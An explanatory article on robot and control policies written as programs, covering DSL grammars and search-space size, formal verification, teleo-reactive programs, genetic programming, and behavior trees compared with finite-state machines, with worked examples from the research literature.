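# Robot and control policies written as programs: synthesis, readability and verification

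## What a policy written as a program is

A policy is the rule that determines the next action of a robot or any other controlled system. In current research, that rule is usually a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts until the system behaves well. A programmatic policy is instead a program, usually a short one made of conditions, arithmetic and a few named actions. Its attraction is that a person can read the program, whereas a network's weights mean little to a reader.

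People can write such programs by hand, but most of the research concerns program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification or scores well on some objective. Some of the newest work uses language models in the search. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) uses a language model only to develop programs that play a computer game. The finished programs run without the model, and anyone can inspect them.

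### A robot that follows a wall

One example is a small wheeled robot that should drive along a wall on its right. Its two sensors, one facing forward and one facing right, measure distance in centimeters. The robot can drive straight, curve right (drive ahead while turning), or spin left on the spot.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position and heading, the layout of the room and the charge in the battery. The observation is the part the policy receives, here two numbers. Two spots in different rooms can produce identical readings, and a policy that uses only the current readings must choose the same action in both. For this reason, *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a function from the whole history of observations and actions to the next action,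 whereas the wall follower uses only the current readings.

After each action the robot receives a reward, a number chosen by the task's designer. It might be +1 for every step driven with the wall within 20 cm on the right, and −10 for a collision. The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. With γ at 0.9, two good steps followed by a collision give 1 + 0.9 − 8.1 = −6.2. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return. The expected return is an average over possible runs, because motors slip and sensors err, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs.

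### The language and one program in it

Any such search needs a set of candidates, which can be all the weight settings of one network architecture or all the programs in one language (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*). The language is nearly always a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language made for a particular kind of task. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, advises in his course notes, *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018), that a DSL should have enough expressiveness to solve the problem "but not much more".

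A grammar defines the language. It has four parts: terminals, the symbols that appear in a finished program; non-terminals, which are placeholders; production rules, which state what may replace each placeholder; and a placeholder to start from. This is a grammar for the wall follower, with a vertical bar between alternatives:

```
E ::= A | if B then E else E
A ::= straight | curve-right | spin-left
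B ::= front > t | right > t
t ::= 10 | 20 | 30 | ... | 100
```

Two sensors with ten thresholds each make 20 conditions. To derive a program, start with E and keep replacing placeholders until none remains. E becomes "if B then E else E", the B becomes "front > 30", the last E becomes "spin-left", and so on. One possible result is:

```
if front > 30 then
    if right > 20 then curve-right
    else straight
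else spin-left
```

The robot runs the whole program again at every time step. Suppose the front sensor reads 80 and the right sensor reads 35. The first condition is true, so the program checks the second, which is also true, and the robot curves right, toward the wall it has drifted away from. Later, the readings are 25 and 15. The first condition is now false, so the robot spins left, away from whatever is in front of it. The right sensor's reading does not affect that decision.

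Programs from the research literature can be just as short. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) gives one for CartPole, a standard test in which the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on a hinge. The program pushes left if −0.16 − 0.31 × cart position − 2.1 × cart velocity − 6.6 × pole angle − 2.3 × the pole's angular velocity is above zero, and otherwise pushes right. It earns the maximum score of 500.

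Many branches of a program end in a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller instead of a fixed move. A PID controller computes a continuous command, such as a steering angle, from the error, which is the gap between a target and a measured value. It multiplies the current error, the running sum of past errors, and the error's rate of change each by its own constant, then adds the three results. If a robot should stay 20 cm from a wall, the first term steers harder the further the robot is from that distance, the second corrects a lasting drift, and the third damps the swing back.

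### Why finding a good program is hard

The number of programs in the wall follower's small language grows rapidly with nesting depth. There are 3 programs with no condition, one for each action. A program with at most one level of nesting is either one of those 3 or an if-then-else with 20 possible conditions and 3 possible actions in each branch, which makes 3 + 20 × 3 × 3 = 183. The count for each further level is 20 times the square of the previous count, plus 3.

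| Levels of nesting allowed | Programs | Time to try them all, at one second each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 seconds |
| 1 | 183 | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 669,783 | nearly 8 days |
| 3 | about 9 trillion | about 284,000 years |

The program traced above has two levels. Many of the others are written differently but behave the same. For example, "if front > 30 then straight else straight" does the same thing as "straight", and the 183 programs with up to one level behave in only 123 distinct ways. Solar-Lezama calls such duplicates symmetries, and notes that some search methods benefit greatly from a grammar that rules them out.

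A tighter grammar can cut the number of possible programs much further. The language in *DiPRL* is nearly the same as the wall follower's, but the then-branch must be a plain action and only the else-branch may contain another condition. Under that restriction, three levels of nesting allow 658,983 wall-following programs instead of 9 trillion. The restriction also excludes the program traced above, because its first condition, "front > 30", leads to another condition rather than an action. Rearranging the program does not help, because every condition of the form "sensor above threshold" covers readings that call for different actions. This is a small example of what researchers call a representation gap, the performance lost because the best policy cannot be expressed in the chosen language. Adding conditions of the form "sensor at or below threshold" would close the gap. Hu and colleagues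 avoid this particular problem because their conditions are weighted sums, and a negative weight turns "above" into "below".

*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon, 2024) describes the design of a policy language as a compromise between making it rich enough to contain the optimal policies and keeping it simple enough that its programs stay readable, verifiable and learnable. The wall follower shows how many policies a simple language can leave out. Ten thresholds divide each sensor's range into 11 intervals, so the pair of readings falls into one of 121 boxes. Choosing freely among three actions in each box gives 3¹²¹ policies, about 5 × 10⁵⁷. Programs with eight levels of nesting can express any of these policies, but programs with three levels can express at most 9 trillion of them.

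Someone who knows roughly what the policy should look like can write a sketch, a partial program or restricted grammar that fixes the policy's shape and leaves gaps for the search to fill. In a minimal example from Solar-Lezama's *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, the programmer writes t = x × ?? and requires that t equal x + x, and the synthesizer replaces the question marks with 2. For the robot, a sketch might be "if front > ?? then (if right > ?? then ?? else ??) else spin-left". This leaves two thresholds and two actions open, so there are 10 × 10 × 3 × 3 = 900 programs to try, which takes a quarter of an hour at one second each. When Verma and colleagues searched for programs to drive a simulated racing car, a sketch built from PID controllers led to programs that completed the race, but without a sketch the search found none within twelve hours.

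A neural network has far more possible settings than any of these languages has short programs, but it can still be trained because training does not try the settings one by one. A slight change to a weight slightly changes the probabilities of the actions, and so the expected return. The training procedure can therefore estimate a gradient, the direction in which to move all the weights at once to raise the return. A program's structure has no such gradient, because it cannot be changed by arbitrarily small steps. No program lies a thousandth of the way from "front > 30" to "right > 20", for example. Programs that differ by only one symbol can also earn very different returns. Replacing "spin-left" with "straight" in the wall follower makes the robot drive into the next wall it meets, while replacing 30 with 40 only makes it turn a little earlier. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma,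 2021), a doctoral thesis, describes the space of programs as typically vast and non-smooth, which makes direct search through it intractable.

Numbers inside a program are a partial exception. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, treat a policy as a discrete structure plus a list of real-valued parameters, such as thresholds and weights. Once the structure is fixed, ordinary reinforcement learning can tune the parameters if a smooth blend replaces the hard switch between branches. With a hard switch, moving a threshold from 30 to 30.1 changes a run only if some reading falls between the two. Qiu and Zhu reject training every structure separately and keeping the best, because it would take too much computation. For example, the wall follower with its thresholds left open has 885 structures of up to two levels and about 1.6 million of up to three, and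 a single training run may take millions of steps in the environment.

Researchers also differ on the goal of the search. Verma and colleagues define the problem as finding the permitted program with the highest expected return. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) defines it as approximating a given target policy with a program. Imitation is usually easier, but it requires an existing policy worth copying.

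### Testing, proof and three claims

However a program was found, its owner will want to know whether it is safe to run. Testing checks some inputs, while a proof covers all of them. In the sketch with the question marks, for example, filling the gap with 7 passes the test on x = 0, since 7 × 0 and 0 + 0 are both zero, but fails on x = 1. Solar-Lezama's synthesizer proposes a filling that works on a few inputs, and a second tool searches for an input on which it fails. The synthesizer adds each failing input to the list for its next attempt. The process stops when the second tool establishes that no failing input exists within the bounds the user has set.

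A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. One main kind is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, for instance that the robot never drives ahead while the front sensor reads 30 cm or less. The other is a progress property, which requires that something good eventually happens, such as the robot coming within 20 cm of a wall. The wall follower has the safety property because both of its driving actions run only when "front > 30" is true. It lacks the progress property because in a large empty hall both readings stay high, and the robot curves right in circles until the battery runs out. The one-word program "spin-left" also has the safety property, but it only turns the robot in place.

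An SMT solver, such as Z3, decides whether any input satisfies a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. To prove the safety property, one uses the solver to search for a violation, meaning readings where "front" is at most 30 and the program's output is "straight" or "curve-right". The solver finds that no such readings exist, which proves the property for every possible pair of readings. Model checking examines all the reachable states of a formal model against a specification. For the robot, the model could be a room of 30 by 30 squares with four headings, 3,600 states in all, together with rules for how each action moves the robot from one state to another. Because this model includes motion, one can check for collisions and endless circling as well as check single decisions. When there are too many states to list, a proof can use an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains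 the starting states and that the robot can never leave.

The case for programmatic policies rests on three claims, all made by Hu and colleagues: people can read the policies, edit them, and prove that they behave correctly. Each claim can be true without the others.

A policy written as a program can still be too complex to read. A wall follower with eight full levels of nesting contains 255 conditions. An SMT solver could easily check its safety property, but hardly anyone could follow the program. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng et al., 2021) makes the general point that a person may be unable to work through a very deep decision tree by hand, yet able to work through a neural network with only a few hidden nodes. An engineer who understands none of the 255 conditions can still make a useful edit by putting "if front > 10 then" before the whole program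 and "else spin-left" after it. The robot then never drives ahead with an obstacle within 10 cm of the front sensor, whatever the rest of the program does.

The short wall follower has the opposite problem. Anyone can read it in a few seconds, but nobody can prove that the robot never touches a wall without a model of how far it rolls after a command and how far its sensors err. On a slippery floor, the claim may be false. A program that is easy to read can also be hard to edit. A PID controller fits on one line and each of its terms has a plain meaning, but raising one constant can make the robot weave from side to side until someone retunes the other two.

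## Early robot control programs, written by hand and evolved

The wall follower reruns its whole program from the top at every time step. In 1994 Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, built a general style of robot programming on that idea in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*. Such programs head for a goal ("teleo") and respond at once when the surroundings change ("reactive").

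### Teleo-reactive programs

A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The robot goes down the list to the first condition that is true and performs its action. Most actions continue until a different rule takes over. "Move", for example, keeps driving the robot ahead. Nilsson asks the programmer to imagine an electrical circuit that evaluates every condition continuously, although his own robots approximated this with a fast loop and very short steps. By contrast, a subroutine in a conventional program that runs into something unexpected keeps control until it finishes, unless the programmer wrote an interrupt.

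One of Nilsson's programs makes a simulated robot pick up a bar in a two-dimensional world. The bar's midline is the line that crosses its center at a right angle, and the midline zone is the part of that line from which the robot can sensibly approach the bar.

```
is-grabbing                     → do nothing
at-bar-center and facing-bar    → grab-bar
on-bar-midline and facing-bar   → move
on-bar-midline                  → rotate
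facing-midline-zone             → move
otherwise                       → rotate
```

Suppose the robot starts well to one side of the bar and faces away from it. Only the last condition holds, so the robot rotates. Once it faces the midline zone, the fifth rule applies and it drives there. On the midline it rotates toward the bar (fourth rule), drives up to it (third) and grabs it (second). The first condition now holds, so the robot stays still.

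Now suppose another robot drags the bar sideways during the approach. The first robot is no longer on the midline, so it drops back to the fifth or sixth rule and lines itself up again. If the other robot instead pushes the bar right up to the gripper, the second condition becomes true early and the first robot grabs the bar at once. The same rules handle both events, so the programmer didn't have to write code specifically for either one.

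The order of the rules comes from working backward. The programmer puts the goal at the top, asks what must be true for a single action to achieve it, writes that down as the second condition, and continues in the same way. The result should have two properties:

- **Regression:** each action, if the robot keeps it up while its condition is the first true one, normally brings about a condition higher in the list.
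- **Completeness:** at least one condition is true in every situation. A final "otherwise" rule is enough to ensure this.

If a program has both properties, the robot always has something to do, and whatever it does moves it up the list. The bar program can climb at most five times before it reaches the top. Nilsson concludes that such a program always achieves its goal if sensing and actions never fail. For real robots, he claims only that the program eventually reaches its goal if the environment does not frustrate the actions "too often", a frequency he deliberately leaves undefined. The wall follower from the previous section is complete because its last "else" catches every remaining case, but it lacks regression, as its endless circling in an empty hall shows.

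If "facing-bar" required a perfect heading, any slight wobble while driving would make it false, and the robot would keep switching between moving and rotating. Nilsson therefore assumes some hysteresis, meaning that a condition, once true, stays true through small deviations.

An action can also be another teleo-reactive program. Nilsson's navigation program *amble* has three rules: if the robot is at the destination, it does nothing; if the direct path is clear, it goes straight there; otherwise, *amble* calls itself to take the robot to a point beside the obstacle. The robot keeps checking the conditions at every level, so if somebody removes the obstacle during a detour, it heads straight for the destination.

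Nilsson's group also wrote wall-following and corridor-following programs for a real robot with 16 infrared and 16 sonar sensors. They developed the programs in a simulator and had to change them very little for the real robot. Nilsson reports that the robot coped with large sonar errors, people in the hallway and deliberate attempts to confuse it, but gives no success rates.

### Limits, and what TeleoR added

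Robustness makes these programs harder to debug. Nilsson found that a program with mistakes sometimes works rather well because it is designed to cope with the unexpected, and that the mistakes may cause no trouble until someone uses the program inside a larger one. The constant checking also uses a lot of computation, mostly on conditions that are irrelevant at that moment.

The programs are also limited in what they can express. Each has a single goal, a state of the world to bring about, and Nilsson left open how a robot should avoid other states along the way or choose between conflicting goals. The rules have no memory. His robots stored what they had seen in a separate model of the world, and he warned that letting rules write to this model directly could make the behavior unstable. The format also provides no way to send messages to other robots.

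TeleoR, an extended language by Keith Clark of Imperial College London and Peter Robinson of the University of Queensland, addresses most of these limits. A TeleoR robot stores beliefs, which consist of facts that the sensors keep updating and fixed knowledge for drawing conclusions from them. The *TeleoR User Guide* (Clark and Robinson, 2021) includes timed sequences of actions and robots that send each other messages while they collect bottles together. A robot can also have several tasks at once, and if two of them need the same arm, one waits in a queue (*Task goals and multi-tasking*). An announcement of a talk at Imperial College London calls "task atomic" procedures the most important addition. They let tasks share arms and grippers without deadlock, a standstill in which each task holds something that another one needs.

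### Proving that a rule makes progress

Nilsson suggested that a verifier with a model of the actions' effects could at least check the regression property. Clark, Dongol and Robinson (2019), in *Temporal Logic Semantics for Teleo-Reactive Robotic Agent Programs*, carried out such a check by hand for one rule of a program that drives a robot to a bottle:

```
bottle in view and close   → do nothing
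bottle in view and near    → approach at 3 cm per second until close
bottle in view and far     → approach at 4.5 cm per second until near
otherwise                  → turn right
```

They proved that the last rule has the regression property, meaning that if the robot sees no bottle, turning will eventually bring one into view. The proof uses linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. It assumes that a command to turn makes the robot turn at the commanded speed, that the robot does not drive forward without a command to move, and that nothing outside the robot changes its speed. It also assumes that the camera reports a bottle exactly when one is in front, and that if the robot keeps turning on the spot for as long as no bottle is in front of it, one eventually will be.

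The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that from some moment on no bottle is ever in front of the robot. The camera then never detects one, so the last rule stays in force and the robot turns on the spot forever. By the final assumption, a bottle must eventually be in front of the robot, which contradicts the supposition.

The proof depends mostly on that final assumption, which rules out a table that stays empty and a person who always moves the bottle behind the robot's back. The proof establishes only one thing about the program, which is that it never interrupts the turn until a bottle appears. It does not show that the robot reaches the bottle. Clark and colleagues point out that if someone moves the bottle away whenever the robot gets close, the robot will chase it until its battery runs out.

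### Evolving programs

To write a teleo-reactive program, a programmer must know which conditions lead to the goal. Genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza introduced in 1992, requires only a way to score programs. It represents each program as a tree whose inner nodes are operations such as if-then-else and whose leaves are sensor readings, constants and movements.

The search starts with a population of random trees. It runs each one on the task and gives it a fitness score. To fill the next generation, it selects parents, often by tournament, which means drawing a few programs at random and taking the fittest. Crossover then swaps a branch of one parent with a branch of another. Mutation randomly changes a single program, and some programs carry over unchanged. After many generations, the search returns the best program it has found. Researchers have evolved behavior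 trees and state machines in the same way, and in some recent systems a language model proposes the changes.

Crossover is easy to try on the wall follower. Here are two parents, with square brackets around the branches to swap:

```
if front > 30 then [if right > 20 then curve-right else straight]
else spin-left

if right > 50 then [spin-left]
else straight
```

The swap produces these children:

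```
if front > 30 then spin-left
else spin-left

if right > 50 then (if right > 20 then curve-right else straight)
else straight
```

The first child spins left whatever the sensors read. The second is a new policy, but its inner "else straight" can never run, because any reading above 50 is also above 20. The whole program therefore does the same as "if right > 50 then curve-right else straight".

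Koza (1994), in *Evolution of a subsumption architecture that performs a wall following task*, applied the method to following the wall of an irregularly shaped room, a problem that a human programmer had already solved. The programmer's solution was a subsumption architecture, which stacks simple behaviors in layers, some of which can override others. According to Marc Ebner's *Evolution of a control architecture for a mobile robot*, Koza's simulated robot had twelve sonar sensors and four movements: 30 cm forward, 40 cm back, and a turn of 30 degrees to either side. Ebner and Zell report in *Evolving a behavior-based control architecture* that a population of 1,000 produced a successful program of 145 nodes in generation 57. Every test began from the same position, so the result is weak evidence that the program would work from other starting positions.

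In *Genetic Programming Controlling a Miniature Robot*, Nordin and Banzhaf (1995) evolved obstacle-avoidance programs on a real Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot with infrared proximity sensors, rather than in a simulator. The population was 30, and each program controlled the robot for 400 milliseconds at a time. A program's fitness had a "pain" part, the sum of the proximity readings, and a "pleasure" part for going straight and fast, without which the robot could have scored well by standing still. A run took 40 to 60 minutes, enough for 6,000 to 9,000 tests. The evolved program still avoided obstacles when the researchers moved them or put the robot in a completely different environment.

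In *An On-Line Method to Evolve Behavior and to Control a Miniature Robot* (1996), Nordin and Banzhaf evolved programs as lists of machine instructions instead of trees, because machine code runs faster and takes less memory. They also added a second task, following an object. Waiting for the robot to move slowed learning. In *Real Time Control of a Khepera Robot using Genetic Programming* (1997), they had the system also learn from stored past experiences, and it learned to avoid obstacles in 1.5 minutes, about 40 times as fast as before.

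### Bloat and unreadable code

Nordin and Banzhaf's programs are hard to read, although each instruction is simple. According to Ebner, the instructions are addition, subtraction, multiplication, bitwise logic and bit shifts. If a program sets a motor speed by shifting one sensor reading by two bits and combining it bitwise with another, the calculation has no obvious meaning in terms of walls and distances.

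Tree programs have a different problem, bloat, which Bazrkar, Nemati and Salimi (2014) describe in *Controlling Bloat in Genetic Programming for Sloving Wall Following Problem* as growth in average tree size without a corresponding gain in fitness. The second child above shows how it begins. Its dead branch does not lower its fitness, so selection does not remove it. Dead code can even help a program's descendants, because most changes to working code make it worse, while a change inside a dead branch has no effect on behavior. Many more long programs than short ones produce any given behavior, so random changes also tend to make programs longer.

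Ebner and Zell's own experiments produced both extremes. They used a B21, a service robot large enough to do damage in a collision, in a short stretch of corridor. Koza's original language gave no results in their preliminary runs, so they simplified the task. The robot drove at a constant 10 cm per second, programs controlled only its turning, and they combined the data from 24 sonar sensors into six readings. The fitness function rewarded survival time and penalized unbalanced turning, because a robot could otherwise avoid collisions by driving in circles.

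In simulation, with a population of 75, the best program from 20 runs had five nodes. It turns the robot left if the front-right reading is no greater than the front-left reading and right otherwise, which steers it away from the nearer wall. The experiment on the real robot took 197 hours over two months. The average survival time rose from 12.9 seconds in the first generation to a peak of 196.7 seconds in generation 40. The best program survived eight of ten five-minute tests. It had 457 nodes, and Ebner and Zell left it out of their paper because of its size.

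The comparison between simulation and reality is not a fair one, since there was only one real run and it tested each program twice instead of three times. But both programs came from the same small language and the same fitness formula, so neither the language nor the formula made the result readable. The language even made long programs harder to follow, because a command to turn also returned a sensor reading. The command could therefore appear inside a condition, where it both started a turn and supplied a number for the comparison, so a reader had to read the conditions too to find out what the robot did.

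### Putting a price on length

In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) evolved control policies written as formulas, and the search took each formula's length into account. The method was meant for machines such as gas and wind turbines, where a bad policy is too costly to try out. They therefore trained neural networks on recorded data to predict how the system responds to each action, and tested the formulas only on this learned model.

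A formula's complexity is the sum of the values assigned to its parts: 1 for a variable, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication, 2 for a division, 4 for a logical "and" or "or", and 5 for an "if". An engineer who finds some operations harder to read can change these values. The formula in the CartPole program from the previous section has a complexity of 17: five constants (four weights and the −0.16 at the start), four variables, four multiplications and four subtractions. The search caps complexity at 100 and tree depth at five, and a simplification step replaces, for instance, the sum of two constants with a single constant. Mutation changes only the constants, typically by around 10%, and keeps the new version only if it scores better. The search gives the engineer the best formula for each level of complexity, which shows how much performance a longer formula adds.

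Some tasks need only a very simple formula. In mountain car, a standard test, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A formula of complexity 1 got the car to the top by setting the force equal to the car's velocity, so the car was always pushed in the direction it was already moving. The neural policy for the same task would have a complexity of 1,581 if written out as a formula.

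The hardest test was the industrial benchmark, a simulator that imitates difficulties common to industrial plants, such as delayed effects, noise and hidden variables. The policy adjusts three controls, velocity, gain and shift, to keep resource consumption and wear low. On the learned model, the typical evolved formula did worse than a neural policy with a complexity of 43,617. On the benchmark itself, formulas with a complexity of 11 or more did better than the neural policy. Hein and colleagues conclude that the network had adapted to errors in the learned model, which the simple formulas could not do to the same extent. Because the neural policy was trained on that same model, the result does not show that short formulas would beat a network trained directly on the benchmark. Formulas evolved to imitate the neural policy performed very poorly on the benchmark.

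Ten independent runs also produced similar formulas. In the published examples, the change in shift always depends on the shift a few steps earlier and on the setpoint, an outside demand such as the load on a power plant. An engineer could take that agreement as a sign that the pattern reflects the plant rather than chance in a single run. However, the study had no engineers read the formulas, and complexity is only a stand-in for readability. A complete policy consists of three equations, with some inputs from ten or more steps earlier. The inputs are also rescaled, so a shift of 1 in an equation corresponds to about 79 on the control's scale of 0 to 100.

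## How state machines and behavior trees run, are learned and are checked

Industrial robots usually run on finite-state machines, while much robotics research has moved to behavior trees, which began in computer games. In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) used each format to program the same task, in which a robot arm on a wheeled base fetches a cube from a table and takes it to a delivery station.

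State machines and behavior trees differ mainly in memory. A state machine keeps track of its current mode, while a plain behavior tree, like Nilsson's teleo-reactive programs, starts again from the top at every step and keeps nothing from the step before.

### One task in both forms

A finite-state machine policy, as Rajabpour and colleagues define it, has a finite set of modes, a starting mode, some final modes and two functions. The action function α gives the action for the current mode and observation, and the transition function δ gives the next mode. In mode m with observation o, the robot performs α(m, o) and moves to mode δ(m, o). It stops when it reaches a final mode. In the fetch task, each working mode has one action:

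```
drive to cube      → pick up cube, once the robot is at the cube
pick up cube       → drive to station, once the cube is in hand
drive to station   → place cube, once the robot is at the station
place cube         → done, once the cube is at the station
any of these four  → selector, if the action fails
selector           → whichever mode fits the situation, or done
```

The first four lines would be enough if nothing went wrong. The selector is a mode that checks the situation after a failure and picks the mode to continue from. Without it, the robot would have to restart the whole task after any failure.

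A behavior tree has conditions and actions as its leaves. Many times a second, the root receives a signal called a tick and passes it down. A condition that receives the tick returns success or failure. An action returns success if it has achieved its goal, failure if it cannot, and running if it needs more time. Two kinds of inner node decide where the tick goes next:

- **Sequence:** ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that returns failure or running, which it then returns itself. It returns success only if every child succeeds.
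- **Fallback** (also called a selector, though it is unrelated to the selector mode above): ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that returns success or running. It returns failure only if every child fails.

This is the fetch task as a tree, with children indented under their parent:

```
fallback
    cube at station?
    sequence
        fallback
            cube in hand?
            sequence
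                fallback
                    robot at cube?
                    drive to cube
                pick up cube
        fallback
            robot at station?
            drive to station
        place cube
```

On the first tick, "cube at station?", "cube in hand?" and "robot at cube?" all fail, so the tick reaches "drive to cube", which returns running. The same thing happens on every tick until the robot arrives. Then "robot at cube?" succeeds and the tick goes on to "pick up cube". If the cube slips out of the gripper on the way to the station, "cube in hand?" fails on the next tick and the robot goes back for it.

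The order of the children matters. If a programmer puts the "robot at station?" branch before the "cube in hand?" branch, the robot drives to the station empty-handed and then sets off for the cube. As soon as it leaves the station, "robot at station?" fails and the robot turns back, repeating this cycle forever. Iovino and colleagues call this chattering.

### Adding a new behavior

Suppose the robot should now recharge whenever its battery falls below 20%. In the tree, the programmer puts a new root on top:

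```
sequence
    fallback
        battery at least 20%?
        recharge
    (the whole fetch tree, unchanged)
```

That takes eight edits, four to add nodes and four to add connecting lines, where one edit adds, removes or replaces a single node or line. The state machine also needs eight: one new mode, a transition from that mode to itself while charging continues, one from it back to the selector, and one into it from each of the five other modes.

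Iovino and colleagues counted the edits for several such changes:

| Change | Behavior tree | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Tuck in the arm after grasping | 6 | 5 |
| Try a slower, safer drive if the first one fails | 2 | 4 |
| Dock at the end | 8 | 5 |
| Recharge when the battery is low | 8 | 8 |
| Recharge, in a task with five cubes to find and fetch | 6 | 26 |

Neither format has a clear advantage in the small task. The tree has an advantage in the large one because recharging can interrupt any mode, so the state machine needs a transition from every mode. The programmer must also add the battery test to the code of each mode, which the count doesn't include. If the robot should later shut down in an emergency, with priority over recharging, the programmer only has to put two branches of the tree in the right order, whereas in the machine the tests have to be in the right order in every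 mode.

However, the tree for the five cubes is larger, with 153 nodes and lines to the state machine's 114. Iovino and colleagues concede that a state machine is easier to follow at first, because its arrows show everything that can happen next, whereas a tick can move the robot to any part of a tree. They did not test either format on users. The simulated robot behaved much the same under both, and a real robot completed the task with both.

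### What a plain behavior tree cannot remember

In these experiments the battery refilled instantly. With a battery that charges gradually, the tree above would send the robot back to work as soon as the charge reached 20%. To charge fully, a robot at 50% must keep charging if it has already started, and otherwise keep working. A state machine can distinguish these cases by its current mode. A plain tree could test whether the robot is at the charging station, but then the robot would also stop to charge whenever its work took it past the station.

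Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, made this limit precise. They call a policy reactive if its action depends only on the latest observation and not on earlier ones. They proved that plain behavior trees, teleo-reactive programs and decision trees can all express every reactive policy and nothing else. The fetch tree, for example, chooses the same actions as this teleo-reactive program:

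```
cube at station                       → do nothing
cube in hand and robot at station     → place cube
cube in hand                          → drive to station
robot at cube                         → pick up cube
otherwise                             → drive to cube
```

State machines can express more policies than plain behavior trees can. For example, no plain tree can express the simple policy "do A until it succeeds, then do B forever", because the tree must choose A again if the starting observation ever returns.

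One way programmers can add memory to a tree is with a special node, such as a sequence with memory, which skips the children that have already succeeded until the whole sequence has finished. Biggar and colleagues proved that such nodes let a tree express more, but still not everything a state machine can. Their counterexample is a machine that starts with A, then alternates between B and C as each succeeds, and returns to A only when C fails. At one point the tree has to choose B while B is reporting failure. The whole tree then fails, which resets its memory, so on the next tick it chooses A, whereas the machine moves on to C.

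Memory nodes also make a tree less responsive. If the new root of the recharging tree were a sequence with memory, the robot would check its battery at the start and not again until it had delivered the cube.

The other way is a blackboard, a shared memory that the nodes can read and write. To convert any state machine, the programmer numbers its modes, stores the current number on the blackboard and gives the tree one branch per mode. Colledanchise and Ögren, and others, used this construction to prove that behavior trees can do whatever state machines can. Biggar and colleagues object that the result is not really a tree, because the order of its branches doesn't matter and no branch makes sense without the others. If a task needs modes, they suggest drawing the state machine explicitly, perhaps with a behavior tree inside each mode.

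### Changing one part without disturbing the rest

Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020) had already studied why trees are easy to change, in *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*. They represent a reactive policy as a graph of its conditions and actions, with arrows that show where each result leads. A module is a group of nodes that the rest of the graph can enter at only one point. All arrows that leave the group for the same result must also lead to the same place. In a behavior tree, the modules correspond exactly to the subtrees.

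Replacing a module affects the rest of the policy no more than replacing a single action would, which helps with proofs as well as editing. An engineer who has verified the fetch tree and then rewrites its "cube in hand?" branch can check the new branch on its own, as long as it still does what the original proof assumed.

The paper also measures how well a policy divides into modules. Cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure in software engineering, is the number of independent loops in a graph, ignoring the direction of the arrows, plus one. Essential complexity is the highest value left after folding each module into a single node, and it is always 1 for behavior trees. Iovino and colleagues report a complexity of 1 for the fetch tree and 14 for the state machine, but these figures compare a folded tree with an unfolded machine. By the same formula, the unfolded fetch tree has a complexity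 of 4.

### Learning a state machine from a teacher without loops

State machines suit tasks that repeat a maneuver an unknown number of times. In the main example of Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, a car has to leave a parking space between two other cars. The tighter the space, the more often it must go forward and back. The learned machine has three working modes:

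```
forward-left (speed 2.4, steering 0.35)
    → back-right, when the gap in front is at most 0.31
    → forward-right, when x is at most −1.13
back-right (speed −2.0, steering −0.09)
    → forward-left, when the gap behind is at most 0.33
forward-right (speed 1.6, steering −0.35)
    → end, when the heading is at most 1.58
```

Here x is the car's sideways position, and the car is far enough out to leave once x passes −1.13. Until then, the car alternates between the first two modes, so the same machine works whether that takes two rounds or ten.

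Such machines are hard to learn. The switches between modes are discrete, so gradients help little. Imitating a neural network action by action also works poorly, because the recorded actions do not show which mode a state machine should be in. Inala and colleagues therefore train the machine, which they call the student, on whole runs from a teacher with a similar structure.

The teacher is a set of plans, one for each of several starting positions. A plan is a fixed list of actions and durations, with no conditions or loops, such as forward-left for two seconds, then back-right for one second, then forward-left for three. The durations and steering angles are real numbers, and there is a model of the car's motion, so the search can use gradients to improve a plan. To let durations vary smoothly, the search keeps the number of simulation steps in each action fixed and changes the length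 of a step.

A plan that is merely good may still be useless for teaching. If the car leaves one space by one trick and a similar space by a completely different one, no small state machine can reproduce both. The teacher therefore looks for the plan τ that maximizes

λR(τ) + log p(τ | π, x₀)

R(τ) is the plan's reward, which is zero if the car gets out safely and negative otherwise. The second term is the log probability that the current student π, treated as a machine with some randomness, would produce the same run from the starting position x₀. The constant λ sets the weight of the reward relative to the second term.

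The algorithm then trains the student on the plans by estimating which mode each segment belongs to, fitting one action to each mode, and searching for conditions that switch modes at the right moments. The teacher revises its plans to suit the new student, and the cycle repeats. In an example with two starting positions, the teacher's plans had a reward of 0 throughout, while the student's rewards rose from −0.30 and −0.36 after the first round to −0.15 and −0.04 after the second.

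Inala and colleagues report that their state machines could handle tighter spaces than any in training, while neural policies did well only on spaces like those in training. Rajabpour and colleagues later retested the comparison and dispute that the neural format itself caused the difference.

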